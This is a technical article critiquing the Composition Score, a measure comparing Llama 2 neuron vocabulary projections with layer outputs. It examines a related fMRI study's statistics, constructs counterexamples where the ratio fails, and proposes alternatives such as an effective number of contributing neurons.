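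A flat prediction can even be the closest to the layer's. In the two-neuron example, the uniform prediction is 0.208 from the layer's, less than half the distance of either neuron's. A third neuron whose value vector was all zeros would contribute nothing to the output and still have the prediction closest to the layer's.

### Including or leaving out the coefficient

Gao and colleagues leave out the coefficient, so they compare unweighted vectors with a weighted sum. The four-neuron layer from the beginning, in which "tea" had 59%, "coffee" 40% and "juice" 1%, shows how much this can matter.

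| | Coefficient | Distance without the coefficient | Distance with the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Neuron B | −1 | 0.928 | 0.085 |
| Neuron C | 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.269 |
| Neuron D | 0.1 | 0.390 | 0.385 |

Including the coefficients moves neuron B from the farthest to the closest, because its negative coefficient makes it push "juice" down, which is the main thing the layer does. Neuron D's distance hardly changes, but only by coincidence, because its prediction is too confident without its coefficient and too flat with it.

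Including the coefficient gives each neuron the right sign and makes the distance zero when a single neuron produces the whole output. But it also flattens many predictions. Liu and colleagues found that most coefficients in gated models are close to zero, so most neurons' predictions would be nearly uniform and almost equally distant from the layer's.

Geva and colleagues also found that the more confident a value vector's unweighted prediction was, the more likely it was to match the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. Of the 100 most confident value vectors in the model, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the next word in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. One match in 50 is a lenient standard, so this supports only a loose connection between confidence and accuracy.

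*Sharing Matters* (2024) describes another option, which is to add the neuron's write to the residual stream before applying softmax. In the notation used here, with Eₜ for token t's row of the output matrix and x for the stream, the prediction becomes

p(t) ∝ exp(Eₜ · x) × exp(Eₜ · mᵢvᵢ)

This is what the model would predict if it stopped at this layer and only neuron i had written to the stream. A fair comparison would also add the stream to the layer's output. A single write is usually small compared with the stream, so most of these predictions would be close to the stream's own prediction. Their distances from the layer's prediction would then be similar, much as they are when the neurons' predictions are all close to uniform.

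One can avoid the effect of scale by measuring the logits before softmax. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses their kurtosis, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on most others. Multiplying all the logits by the same non-zero number, even a negative one, doesn't change their kurtosis, so the result is the same with or without the coefficient. However, kurtosis measures how selective a neuron is, and a neuron can be very selective about tokens unrelated to the layer's prediction.

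## The Composition Score: definition, measurements and the brain-imaging study

For each word it processes, a layer has one Jensen-Shannon distance per neuron. The Composition Score is the smallest of these distances divided by the largest. Gao and colleagues introduced it at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024 as a tool for studying the brain. They wanted to know how much meaning composition each word of a story involves. Meaning composition is the combining of simpler meanings into complex ones, as a listener does with "milk" and "pudding". They knew of no existing way to calculate how much of it a word involves, so they computed the score from a language model and compared it with brain recordings.

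### How to calculate the score

The calculation for one layer and one word has four steps:

1. Project the value vector of every neuron in the layer onto the vocabulary. This gives the neuron predictions p₁, p₂ and so on, which stay the same for every word.
2. Feed the model the text up to the chosen word and project the layer's output. This gives the layer prediction, p.
3. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance d(pᵢ, p) for every neuron.
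4. Divide the smallest distance by the largest:

S = minᵢ d(pᵢ, p) / maxᵢ d(pᵢ, p)

The score lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when all the neurons are about equally far from the layer, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a highly composed output. It is close to 0 when one or two neurons are very close to the layer and the others are much farther away, which they interpret as a less composed output.

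In the earlier example with two neurons and the tokens A, B and C, both neurons are 0.443 from the layer, so the score is 1. This fits the intended interpretation, because the neurons contribute equally and neither ranks the layer's top token first. In the four-neuron layer, the closest neuron, C, is 0.181 from the layer and the farthest, B, is 0.928. The score is 0.181/0.928, or 0.20, which suggests that neuron C dominates, even though removing it changes the layer's prediction less than removing any other neuron.

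The base of the logarithm does not affect the score, because changing it multiplies every distance by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

The neuron predictions leave out the coefficients, so a new input changes the score only by changing the layer prediction. The score also depends on just two neurons, the closest and the farthest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may oversimplify the pattern of distances and suggest entropy or the Gini index as possible refinements.

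### The shortcut

Gao and colleagues calculated the score for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used both the base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model, trained further to follow instructions. The model has 32 layers, 11,008 neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to the configuration file that a user posted on Nvidia's developer forum in *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*. The full calculation therefore requires calculating 352,256 distances for each word, each a sum over 32,000 tokens.

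To save time, Gao and colleagues used only the 3,000 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute activations, about 27% of the layer. They chose this number by running both models on C4, a large collection of web text, and counting how many of the most active neurons made up half of a layer's total absolute activation. The average was 1,744 for the base model and 1,754 for the chat model, or about 16% of the layer, so 3,000 is well above both. This way, the calculation took about one hour per model on a graphics processor.

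Gao and colleagues use this shortcut because the most active neurons contribute most of the output. It also excludes neurons that add almost nothing, which the top-token test of Geva and colleagues would still count as matches. But the size of a neuron's contribution depends on both its activation and the length of its value vector. Gao and colleagues also leave unclear what they mean by "activation". Llama 2 has gated layers, but they describe the layer with the simpler formula for ungated ones and don't specify whether they ranked neurons by the gate or by the whole coefficient.

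The shortcut can also raise the score but never lower it, because leaving neurons out can only increase the smallest distance and decrease the largest, if it changes them at all. Gao and colleagues don't report how much the shortcut raises the score. The difference could be considerable, because the closest or the farthest neuron may be among the 8,008 left out. If distance were unrelated to activation, the closest neuron would be left out 73% of the time.

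The 3,000 most active neurons also differ from word to word, so the score can change just because one neuron with an extreme distance joins or leaves the selection.

### Scores across layers and words

In both Llama 2 models, the mean score rises over the first six layers and then levels off. Gao and colleagues say it rises because the input to a higher layer contains more information about the preceding words, so it is less likely to match one stored memory closely. Another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. A Llama 2 model with random weights has stored no memories and can't make sensible use of context, but its score is close to 1 in every layer, which under the intended interpretation would make it the most highly composed of the three models.

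The highest correlation between any two layers' scores is about 0.59, so even the most similar pair shares only about 35% of its variance. Gao and colleagues had expected each layer to carry distinct information, and they kept all 32 scores for the brain study.

They also looked at the sentence beginnings with the highest and lowest scores. The examples below come from the base model, with the next word of the text in brackets. The text has no punctuation because it comes from an audiobook.

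| Layer | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I was discouraged by the failure of (my) | after grooming oneself in the (morning) |
| 3 | then he added so you also come from the (sky) | I am beginning to (understand) |
| 16 | it would suffice to be able (to) | who are you asked (the) |
| 32 | on what planet have I come down on asked (the) | I would like to see (a) |

In layer 1, text ending in a preposition or conjunction, such as "of" or "by", tends to score low, and text ending in "the" scores high. In layer 3 this pattern seems to reverse. The higher layers show no clear pattern, except that text ending in "able" often scores low. Since "to" nearly always follows "able", one neuron that promotes "to" may nearly match the whole layer's prediction. This would fit Geva and colleagues' suggestion that single neurons store very common patterns. Other cases are harder to explain, such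 as text ending in "asked", which is among the high scores in layer 16 and the low scores in layer 32. Gao and colleagues call their incomplete understanding of these patterns a key limitation of the study.

They also tested how well word frequency and grammatical structure account for the scores. They measured structure by node counts, the number of steps a parser (a program that works out a sentence's grammatical tree) takes between one word and the next. A top-down parser starts from the whole sentence, a bottom-up parser starts from the words, and a left-corner parser combines the two. The fit was weak overall and best in the lowest and highest layers, mainly for word frequency and top-down node counts.

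Gao and colleagues conclude that the scores contain information beyond frequency and syntax. The scores clearly vary for other reasons, but those reasons may have nothing to do with meaning. They could include the word's position in the sentence and how confident the layer's prediction is, which strongly affects Jensen-Shannon distances.

### The brain-imaging experiment

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity with a delay of several seconds. The recordings come from a dataset that Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022) describe in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*. Jixing Li, the paper's first author, also helped develop the Composition Score. In the English part, 49 people listened to a 94-minute audiobook of *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes. They answered comprehension questions after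 each run and got 89.5% right on average. The scanner recorded an image every two seconds, about 2,816 in all. The book has 15,376 words, so each image covers between five and six words.

For every word, Gao and colleagues fed the model the sentence up to that word and took one score from each of the 32 layers. They placed each score at the time its word ended, then smoothed the scores over time with a standard curve for the blood's response to brain activity. The model received each sentence, ten words long on average, without the earlier ones, whereas the listeners had heard the whole story up to that point.

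Gao and colleagues then predicted each listener's signal at each point on the brain's surface as a weighted sum of the 32 scores. They fitted the weights with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights to limit overfitting. They analysed only left-hemisphere regions with a known or suspected role in language, including the whole temporal lobe and parts of the frontal and parietal lobes.

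For comparison, they fitted five control variables by ordinary linear regression: log word frequency, the three node counts and word rate. Word rate marks the end of each word with a 1, so it shows where the brain responds to words in general.

The measure of fit is R², the share of the signal's variance that a regression accounts for. Much of an fMRI signal is noise or unrelated to the story, so Gao and colleagues divided each R² by a noise ceiling, the R² from predicting each listener's signal with the average signal of all listeners. A normalised value of 0.06 therefore means 6% of the ceiling, which is a smaller share of the signal's total variance.

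| | Number of predictors | Maximum normalised R² | Mean normalised R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition Scores, base model | 32 | 0.1774 | 0.0603 |
| Composition Scores, chat model | 32 | 0.1361 | 0.0462 |
| Word rate | 1 | 0.0697 | 0.0229 |
| Log word frequency | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0020 |
| Left-corner node count | 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0018 |
| Top-down node count | 1 | 0.0037 | 0.0011 |
| Bottom-up node count | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

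The base model's mean is 2.6 times that for word rate, and the chat model's mean is twice as high. Gao and colleagues conclude that the Composition Score fits the brain data better than the controls.

To find the regions involved, they tested whether the regression weights differed consistently from zero across the 49 listeners and looked for clusters of at least 20 neighbouring points on the brain's surface. In the next table, t is the average effect relative to its uncertainty, and a negative value means the signal falls as the predictor rises.

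| | Regions (all in the left hemisphere) | Points in cluster | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition Scores, chat model | inferior frontal gyrus, anterior superior temporal gyrus | 517 | 3.52 |
| Word rate | inferior frontal gyrus, anterior superior temporal gyrus, posterior middle temporal gyrus | 948 | 2.99 |
| Left-corner node count | anterior superior temporal gyrus | 217 | −2.54 |
| Log word frequency | superior temporal gyrus | 73 | −2.33 |

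The other two node counts had no significant cluster. For the chat model's scores, the significant layers were 8 to 13 and 21 to 25. The base model's scores gave similar regions.

These are plausible places to look for meaning composition. In a study of compound words, Ciapparelli et al. (2025) found signs of it in the left middle superior temporal sulcus and in BA45, part of the inferior frontal gyrus. But both regions in the Composition Score's cluster also appear in the cluster for word rate, so their location doesn't distinguish composing meanings from hearing words.

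### Thirty-two predictors against one

The comparison of R² values is unfair if Gao and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they used to estimate the weights. Extra predictors nearly always raise R² on that data, because they match some of the noise by chance. With 2,816 images, 32 predictors unrelated to the brain would account for about 1.1% of the variance on average, while one would account for about 0.04%.

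Gao and colleagues don't give the noise ceiling. By a rough calculation, if it were 0.2, 32 useless predictors would reach a normalised R² of about 0.057, almost the same as the base model's 0.060. The ridge penalty would lower this figure, but the smoothness of fMRI signals would raise it, because successive images are similar and amount to fewer than 2,816 independent observations.

The usual safeguard is to estimate the weights on one part of the data and measure the fit on another. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) describes a typical procedure with five rounds, each of which fits the regression on 80% of the data and predicts the remaining 20%. Gao and colleagues mention cross-validation only for choosing the strength of the ridge penalty. Choosing the penalty this way reduces overfitting, but it doesn't make the final R² a measure of fit on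 new data.

The values don't appear to be ordinary in-sample fits either. The mean for bottom-up node counts is 0.0002, below the 0.0004 expected from even a useless predictor, and dividing by the ceiling should have made it larger. The calculation may have included a step that the paper leaves out, so it remains unclear whether the fit was held out.

Simply holding out some of the images would not be enough. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) used the same recordings in *LITcoder*, a software library for predicting brain signals from text and speech. Their results were much better when they assigned images to the training and test sets at random than when they held out continuous blocks of time. When a test image is chosen at random, the training set usually contains images taken shortly before or after it, so a regression can predict it without learning anything about language. *What Are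 Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reports that, with random splits of another dataset, a control containing only timing information had an R² more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL, a language model.

Binhuraib and colleagues held out continuous blocks and still found that the internal states of small language models predicted activity in language regions better than word rate did. Something in Llama 2 would plausibly do so too. But internal states contain far more information than 32 Composition Scores, so this result doesn't show that the scores would pass the same test.

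### Whether the scores add anything to word rate

The cluster analysis is better evidence than the R² values because it doesn't automatically favour the larger set of predictors. The weight of a useless predictor would be positive in some listeners and negative in others, and average about zero. A consistent weight across 49 people suggests that the scores are related to something in the story that affects listeners in similar ways.

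That could be the number of words. Every word adds a positive score to the predictor, so fast speech raises it, whatever the words mean. If a layer's scores all lie between 0.7 and 0.9, ten words add between 7 and 9 and five words add between 3.5 and 4.5, so the predictor mostly follows word rate. Subtracting the layer's mean score from each word's score beforehand would largely prevent this, but Gao and colleagues don't mention doing so. They interpret the overlap with the regions for word rate, frequency and syntax as a sign that meaning composition has many facets, but the overlap with word rate would also arise if the predictors partly measured it.

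A direct test would fit the Composition Scores, word rate and the other controls together in one regression, and check whether including the scores improves predictions for runs left out of the fitting. Gao and colleagues fitted the scores and the controls separately. To account for the number of predictors, one could also compare the trained models' scores with 32 scores from the untrained model. The paper plots the untrained model's regression weights but gives no R² for it.

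The controls also omit some likely alternative explanations. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* reports that sentence length and sentence position explained the fit of an untrained GPT2-XL on one dataset, and that word position accounted for all of its fit on another. Word position could matter here too, because the model started afresh with every sentence. Another obvious control for a score that compares next-word predictions is surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is.

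Gao and colleagues compared the scores with Llama 2's internal states, which they first compressed to 100 numbers. For the states, they found a cluster of 515 points in the left temporal and parietal lobes, which differed from the scores' cluster. They conclude that the states and the scores reflect different aspects of comprehension. However, they tested regression weights for the scores and R² values for the states, so some of the difference may come from the choice of statistic. They also don't report how well the states fitted the brain data overall, so it's unclear whether the scores add anything to the states.

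As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or used the Composition Score in other research. The review *Linguistics and human brain* describes it as a useful step beyond static word vectors, but warns that a match with brain activity doesn't show that models and brains combine meanings in the same way. It recommends testing whether such measures explain anything about brain responses that word frequency, surprisal and similarity to the context don't.

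### Mixing neurons and combining words

Even a perfect measure of how many neurons shape a layer's output would not necessarily measure meaning composition. *How (not) to look for meaning composition in the brain* (2023) explains that, in linguistics, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on the grammar that joins them. The parts are words or pieces of words, such as "book" and "store" in the compound-word study by Nagar and colleagues. In the Composition Score, the parts are neurons, and the result is a prediction of the next word rather than the meaning of a phrase.

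Either kind of combination can occur without the other. If a single neuron responded to the phrase "milk pudding" and supplied nearly all of the layer's output, the model would have combined two words, but the layer would have mixed hardly any neurons. Thousands of neurons can also contribute to the output for a single word with no context.

A poster by Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, suggests that combining words may depend on few units. They looked for units in a Chinese version of Llama 2 whose activity followed the rhythm of phrases and sentences, and found 1,337, or 0.39% of all units. These units also carried information about how deeply a word was embedded in the grammatical structure. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy in a reading test towards chance, while removing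 the same number of random units had no significant effect. During phrase composition, the units' activity resembled activity in the language regions of 35 Chinese readers, including inferior frontal areas.

If that result holds, a layer could do a lot of linguistic composition with a small share of its neurons, and a measure that equates composition with wide participation could wrongly give that layer a low score. However, the poster doesn't test the Composition Score, and the units needed to handle phrases may not produce most of a layer's output.

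Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026, *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*) studied how models combine words by merging the vectors of a word's pieces, or of a phrase's words, into one vector partway through a model. If the model has already formed a stable unit at that point, merging should do little harm. They tested models on tasks such as naming a word from its definition, using only examples that the model answered correctly before merging. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, averaging the pieces of each word near the start of the network lowered accuracy by 25%. The loss was 6% a quarter of the way through and 2% at the end.

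Not every model showed such a steady decline, and Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models spread semantic composition across many layers. Merging also shortens the sequence and changes token positions, so some of the damage may have other causes. Still, the experiment changes what the model can do with words and phrases, whereas the Composition Score's rise over the first six layers describes only how neuron predictions compare with layer predictions.

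Composition also affects what a model should infer, which Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) test in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. A runner who set a new record set a record, but police who arrested an alleged thief did not necessarily arrest a thief. On a test of this kind, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model scored 78 out of 100 and the instruction-tuned version scored 18. The tuned version did better, 73% to 67%, on a test of whether models avoid mistakes such as treating a turncoat as a kind of coat.

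Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between the Composition Scores of the base and chat models. The scores therefore don't seem to track whether a model draws the right conclusions from combined words. Other internal measures have the same limitation. Dhar and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the correct inference from the models' internal states, and the classifiers' accuracy also stayed fairly stable across model versions whose answers differed widely.

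## Cases in which the ratio gives the wrong answer

The Composition Score is supposed to be low when one neuron produces most of a layer's output and high when many neurons produce it together. It is hard to tell whether a real layer's score is correct, because nobody knows in advance whether one neuron or many produced the output. The following examples therefore use small constructed layers whose contributors are known. Each layer has three tokens, A, B and C, and no bias, and each vector is written as its three logits.

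In the simplest case, the two-neuron example with value vectors (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) and coefficients of 1, the score is 1. If the second coefficient falls to 0.1, the layer's logits become (3, 2.2, 0.3), nearly all from neuron 1. Neuron 1's distance is then 0.043, neuron 2's is 0.708, and the score is 0.06. Both results are right, but they depend on neuron 1 having a coefficient of 1 and on the layer having no other neurons.

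### A silent neuron that resembles the output

Suppose the original two-neuron layer gains a third neuron with the value vector (0, 1, 0) and a coefficient of 0. It adds nothing, so the layer's logits are still (3, 4, 3). These are the third neuron's logits with 3 added to each, so the layer and the neuron make the same prediction. The third neuron's distance is therefore zero, and the score falls from 1 to 0. The layer now looks as if the third neuron dominates it, although that neuron contributes nothing and the other two contribute equally.

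The shortcut that Gao and colleagues use, which keeps only the 3,000 most active neurons, would remove this neuron but not necessarily a similar neuron that is slightly active. If the third neuron's coefficient is 0.1, its distance from the layer is 0.021, the other two are each 0.452 away, and the score is 0.05. In Llama 2, the least active of the 3,000 neurons can account for at most one three-thousandth of the layer's total activation, but it could still determine the score by itself.

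The reply also depends on whether Gao and colleagues ranked neurons by the gate or by the whole coefficient, which they leave unclear. If they used the gate alone, a neuron with a gate value of 3 and an input value of 0.01 would rank high, even though its coefficient is only 0.03. Some lookalikes with coefficients near zero would then pass the filter. Ranking by the absolute value of the whole coefficient would exclude them but keep neurons with large negative coefficients, which cause a different error.

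### The size of the coefficient

In the next example, only one neuron in the layer is active. Its value vector is (0.3, 0.2, 0) and its coefficient is 10, so the layer's logits are (3, 2, 0). The layer also has an inactive neuron with the value vector (0, 0.2, 0.3). The score should be close to 0 because one neuron produces the whole output. But the active neuron's distance is 0.344 and the inactive neuron's is 0.439, which gives a score of 0.78, a value meant to indicate a fairly composed output.

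The error arises because the value vector alone gives a nearly flat prediction (38% for A, 34% for B and 28% for C), while the layer gives A 71%. Removing the silent neuron makes the error worse, because the smallest and largest distances are then equal and the score is 1.

Ten identical neurons with the value vector (0.3, 0.2, 0) and coefficients of 1 produce the same output as the lone neuron. Each of them is also 0.344 from the layer, so we can't tell from the distances whether one neuron or ten produced the output.

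A possible fix is to include the coefficient by projecting each neuron's write instead of its value vector. The table shows the results for four layers that all produce the logits (3, 2, 0) and contain the same silent neuron in addition to their active ones.

| Active neurons | Value vector of each | Coefficient of each | Score without coefficients | Score with coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
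| 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 10 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The repair works for the lone neuron, whose write is the layer's whole output. It doesn't change the distances of the ten neurons, because their coefficients are already 1. Each stays 0.344 from the layer, even though it ranks the tokens exactly as the layer does. Their score rises only because the silent neuron's prediction becomes uniform, which reduces that neuron's distance to 0.391.

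With coefficients, the scores in the table increase with the number of contributors, but they aren't a count. Without the silent neuron, the layers with two and ten active neurons both score 1. The scores also depend on the layer's confidence. If the ten value vectors are ten times as long, the ten neurons still contribute equally, but the score falls from 0.88 to 0.60. The repair also doesn't fully solve the problem of the silent lookalike. Its prediction becomes uniform too, and in that layer the uniform prediction is closer to the output than either contributor's, so the score is 0.47 instead of 1.

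A more basic problem is that the first two rows of the table can describe the same neuron. In a gated layer, the coefficient is proportional to the input value, which comes from one of the neuron's two reading vectors. Making that reading vector ten times as long and the value vector one tenth as long leaves the neuron's write unchanged on every input. The model behaves identically, but its score without coefficients moves from 0 to 0.78. The published score therefore depends partly on how the neuron's strength is divided between its reading weights and its value vector.

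How much this matters in Llama 2 depends on how far its coefficients vary, which Gao and colleagues don't report. The gate in such layers has no upper limit, and trained models seem to use that freedom. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* describes experiments on two small trained models in which suppressing large positive gate values made performance worse. (Models trained from the start with a gate that shrinks again for large inputs did about equally well, so a network can manage without large values if it never learns to rely on them.)

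### The sign of the coefficient

Suppose a layer's only active neuron has the value vector (3, 2, 0) and a coefficient of −1. The neuron's prediction is 71% for A, 26% for B and 4% for C. The negative coefficient reverses this ranking, because the layer's logits are (−3, −2, 0), which give 4% for A, 11% for B and 84% for C. The distance between the two predictions is 0.782, even though this neuron alone produced the layer's output.

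If the layer also contains a silent neuron with the value vector (0, 2, 3), that neuron's distance from the output is 0.160 and the score is 0.20. A low score is correct here because one neuron dominates. But the neuron that produced the entire output is the farthest from it, and the closest is the silent one.

Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons of the trained model OLMo-7B in detail. One of them promotes "when" only if its coefficient is negative, and many of its strongest negative responses are to "at" in texts where "at once" would fit. With a positive coefficient, it suppresses "when". Its neuron prediction would therefore rank "when" near the bottom of the vocabulary, even in the contexts where the neuron promotes it most.

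For many of the neurons examined, the strongest responses in one direction were much larger than those in the other. Flipping each value vector to match its neuron's usual sign would help with neurons that nearly always respond in the same direction, but others change direction with the context. Another of the six neurons usually suppresses "again" when its coefficient is positive. After words such as "once", which "again" could plausibly follow, its coefficient can be weakly negative, and the neuron then promotes "again".

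Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both the input reading vector and the value vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a value vector is therefore as arbitrary as its length. In the example, a neuron with the value vector (−3, −2, 0) and a coefficient of 1 would behave the same way, but its distance from the layer would be 0 instead of 0.782. Including the coefficient removes both kinds of arbitrariness, because the neuron's write stays the same.

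### Why an untrained model can score close to 1

Gao and colleagues' untrained model scores about 1 in every layer, probably because its neurons' predictions are flat. A rough calculation supports this explanation, but it is inferred from common settings because Gao and colleagues don't specify how they drew the random weights.

The documentation of Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run open models, gives 0.02 as the default spread (standard deviation) of a Llama model's starting weights. A value vector has 4,096 numbers. Each of its logits is the sum of 4,096 products of two random weights, so the spread of the logits is

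0.02 × 0.02 × √4096 ≈ 0.026

With logits this small, most of the 32,000 tokens have probabilities within about 3% of uniform, and each neuron prediction is about 0.011 from uniform.

The layer's prediction is much less flat, because it adds up 11,008 writes with coefficients typically around 1 in size. The sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number, so the layer's logits have a spread of about 2.7, roughly a hundred times a single neuron's. The layer's prediction is therefore about 0.84 from uniform. By the triangle inequality, every neuron's prediction is roughly 0.82 to 0.85 from the layer's, so the score is at least 0.97.

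Because each neuron's prediction is nearly uniform, the score is near 1 however many neurons contribute. That score is arguably correct for an untrained layer, where thousands of neurons contribute about equally, but it would also be near 1 if only one did. If one of these neurons had a coefficient of 105 and all the others had coefficients of 0, the layer's prediction would be about as far from uniform as before, and the score would still be at least 0.97.

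In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), the database researchers Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues studied searches for the stored item most similar to a query. They divided the distance from the query to the farthest item by the distance to the nearest, which gives the reciprocal of the Composition Score. They proved that this ratio approaches 1 if the spread of the distances becomes small relative to their average. The proof doesn't depend on how distance is calculated, so it could cover the Jensen-Shannon distance too, but it does assume that the query is independent of the items. A layer's output isn't independent of its neurons, though in an untrained layer each neuron has so little influence that the assumption nearly holds.

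In simulations, the nearest and farthest items became hard to tell apart by distance with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions, and a prediction over Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000. But Beyer and colleagues list exceptions to this effect, including a query that exactly matches a stored item, which makes the smallest distance zero. The silent lookalike is an exception of this kind.

A later paper, *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, points out that the theorem concerns the ratio of the two distances, and that the difference between them need not shrink. For the Composition Score, the difference must shrink as the ratio approaches 1, because no Jensen-Shannon distance exceeds 1. At a score of 0.97, the distances of the closest and farthest neurons can differ by at most 0.03.

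Even so, small differences can be informative. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) examines noisy data in which the ratio of the distances approaches 1 as dimensions are added. In some of these cases, the nearest neighbour of a noisy point is still very likely to be the correct one. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't prove that the closest neuron is closest by accident. Testing that would require knowing how large the differences would be by chance.

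### Two distances out of thousands

The score depends on only two distances, so very different layers can have the same score. A layer with one neuron at 0.2 and 10,000 at 0.8 scores 0.25, as does a layer with 10,000 neurons at 0.2 and one at 0.8. Gao and colleagues' interpretation of a low score fits only the first layer.

A single unusual neuron can also change the score greatly. If every neuron in a layer is at 0.6, the score is 1. Adding one neuron at 0.06 reduces it to 0.1, and adding one at 0.9 reduces it to 0.67. Trained layers probably contain neurons that can do this. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares neurons' output vectors with token vectors. Most neurons match no token closely, but a minority do, mainly in the later layers. A neuron that strongly promotes one token could be unusually close to the layer's prediction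 when the layer favours that token, and unusually far from it on most other inputs.

The number of neurons matters too, because a larger sample usually contains more extreme values. Suppose a layer's distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected smallest and largest distances would give a score of about 0.60 with 100 neurons, 0.48 with 3,000 and 0.44 with 11,008. A wider model would therefore tend to score lower than a narrow one for a reason unrelated to composition.

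Gao and colleagues suggest replacing the ratio with entropy or the Gini index. This would be an improvement because both use all the distances, so a single outlier would matter much less. But the distances would still leave out the size and sign of the coefficient.

### What a usable baseline would be

The untrained model is a poor baseline because its predictions are too flat. A trained model could score lower just because its neuron predictions are more confident, whether or not fewer neurons contribute. A better baseline would break the connection between the neurons and the output while keeping the number of neurons and the confidence of every prediction the same.

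*Memorization in image classification* (2026) takes this approach to disagreement among 20 image classifiers. It plots the Jensen-Shannon divergence among their predictions beside the value expected from 20 equally confident models whose top classes are picked independently at random. On test images, the divergence was about the same as this reference value for classifiers trained on random pixels, and much lower for those trained on correctly labelled images.

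For a feed-forward layer, one could shuffle each neuron's probabilities among the tokens. This randomizes which tokens the neuron predicts without changing how confident the prediction is. In the example of the lone neuron with a coefficient of 10, the three probabilities can be arranged in six ways, which give distances from the layer ranging from 0.344 to 0.439. The neuron's actual arrangement gives the smallest distance. This would happen by chance one time in six with three tokens, but almost never with 32,000. The comparison would therefore reveal a close relationship that is not apparent from the score of 0.78.

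Shuffling also removes any general preference for common tokens, so if most neurons and most layer outputs favour words like "the", nearly every neuron would look closer to the layer's prediction than chance. One could check for this by comparing each neuron's distance from that prediction with its distances from the layer's predictions on unrelated texts.

Another baseline would test whether a layer's individual neurons matter by replacing them with random mixtures of them that add up to the same output. One can make the mixtures by applying a random rotation to the list of coefficients and the matching rotation to the value vectors. If the mixtures score similarly, the score doesn't depend on anything special about the neurons. The mixtures' predictions might be flatter than those of the real neurons, so one would also have to compare them at equal confidence.

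*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. It measures a residual, roughly what remains unexplained after adding up the effects of single autoencoder features. This residual fell between early and late layers in eight of nine comparisons, as it would if the features became more additive with depth. It fell just as often for random rotations, so part of the trend has nothing to do with the features. The features had a lower residual than the rotations in all 33 comparisons at matched layers, which is better evidence that they are special. The only comparable control for Gao and colleagues' finding that the score rises over the first six layers is the untrained model.

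None of these baselines would detect a neuron whose prediction matches the layer's but which contributes nothing to it, because the match is far closer than expected by chance.

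## Other ways to count how many neurons contribute

The Composition Score compares predictions without accounting for how much each neuron adds to the output. Measures based on the neurons' writes do account for this, so a silent neuron, which writes nothing, doesn't count. These measures also don't depend on the arbitrary length and sign of the value vectors.

### The size of each write

The simplest measure is a neuron's share of the total size of all the writes in its layer:

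sᵢ = |mᵢ| ‖vᵢ‖ / Σⱼ |mⱼ| ‖vⱼ‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. Geva and colleagues use this formula in their 2022 paper. The shares add up to one and are never negative, so one can turn them into a count, the effective number of contributors:

N = 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

If n neurons have equal shares, each share is 1/n and the squares add up to 1/n, so the effective number N is n. For example, two neurons with equally long value vectors and coefficients of 1 give an effective number of 2. If one coefficient falls to 0.1, the shares become 0.909 and 0.091, and the effective number falls to 1.2.

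Other fields call this formula the participation ratio. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) uses it to count the frequencies in a small network's weights and calls it a "softer count", because each frequency counts according to its power.

The effective number is correct for the four layers, discussed earlier, where the Composition Score was wrong. All four produce the logits (3, 2, 0) and contain a silent neuron.

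| Active neurons | Value vector of each | Coefficient of each | Composition Score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 10 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 5 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 10 |

### Entropy and the Gini index

Gao and colleagues suggested entropy and the Gini index as ways to summarise the neurons' distances. Both make more sense for shares, which reflect what each neuron adds. The entropy of the shares is

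H = −Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ

and raising e to the power H turns it into another count. It also gives 1 for a lone neuron and 10 for ten equal ones, but it gives more weight to small contributions. With coefficients of 1 and 0.1, it is 1.36 instead of 1.2.

The gap can be much larger in a wide layer. Suppose one neuron has half the total size, and 5,000 others share the rest equally. The effective number is 4, while the entropy-based count is 141. Both counts are valid, but the effective number mostly reflects the large contributors, while the entropy-based count also reflects the many small ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) describes the same gap between the two formulas in a study of the variety in language models' answers.

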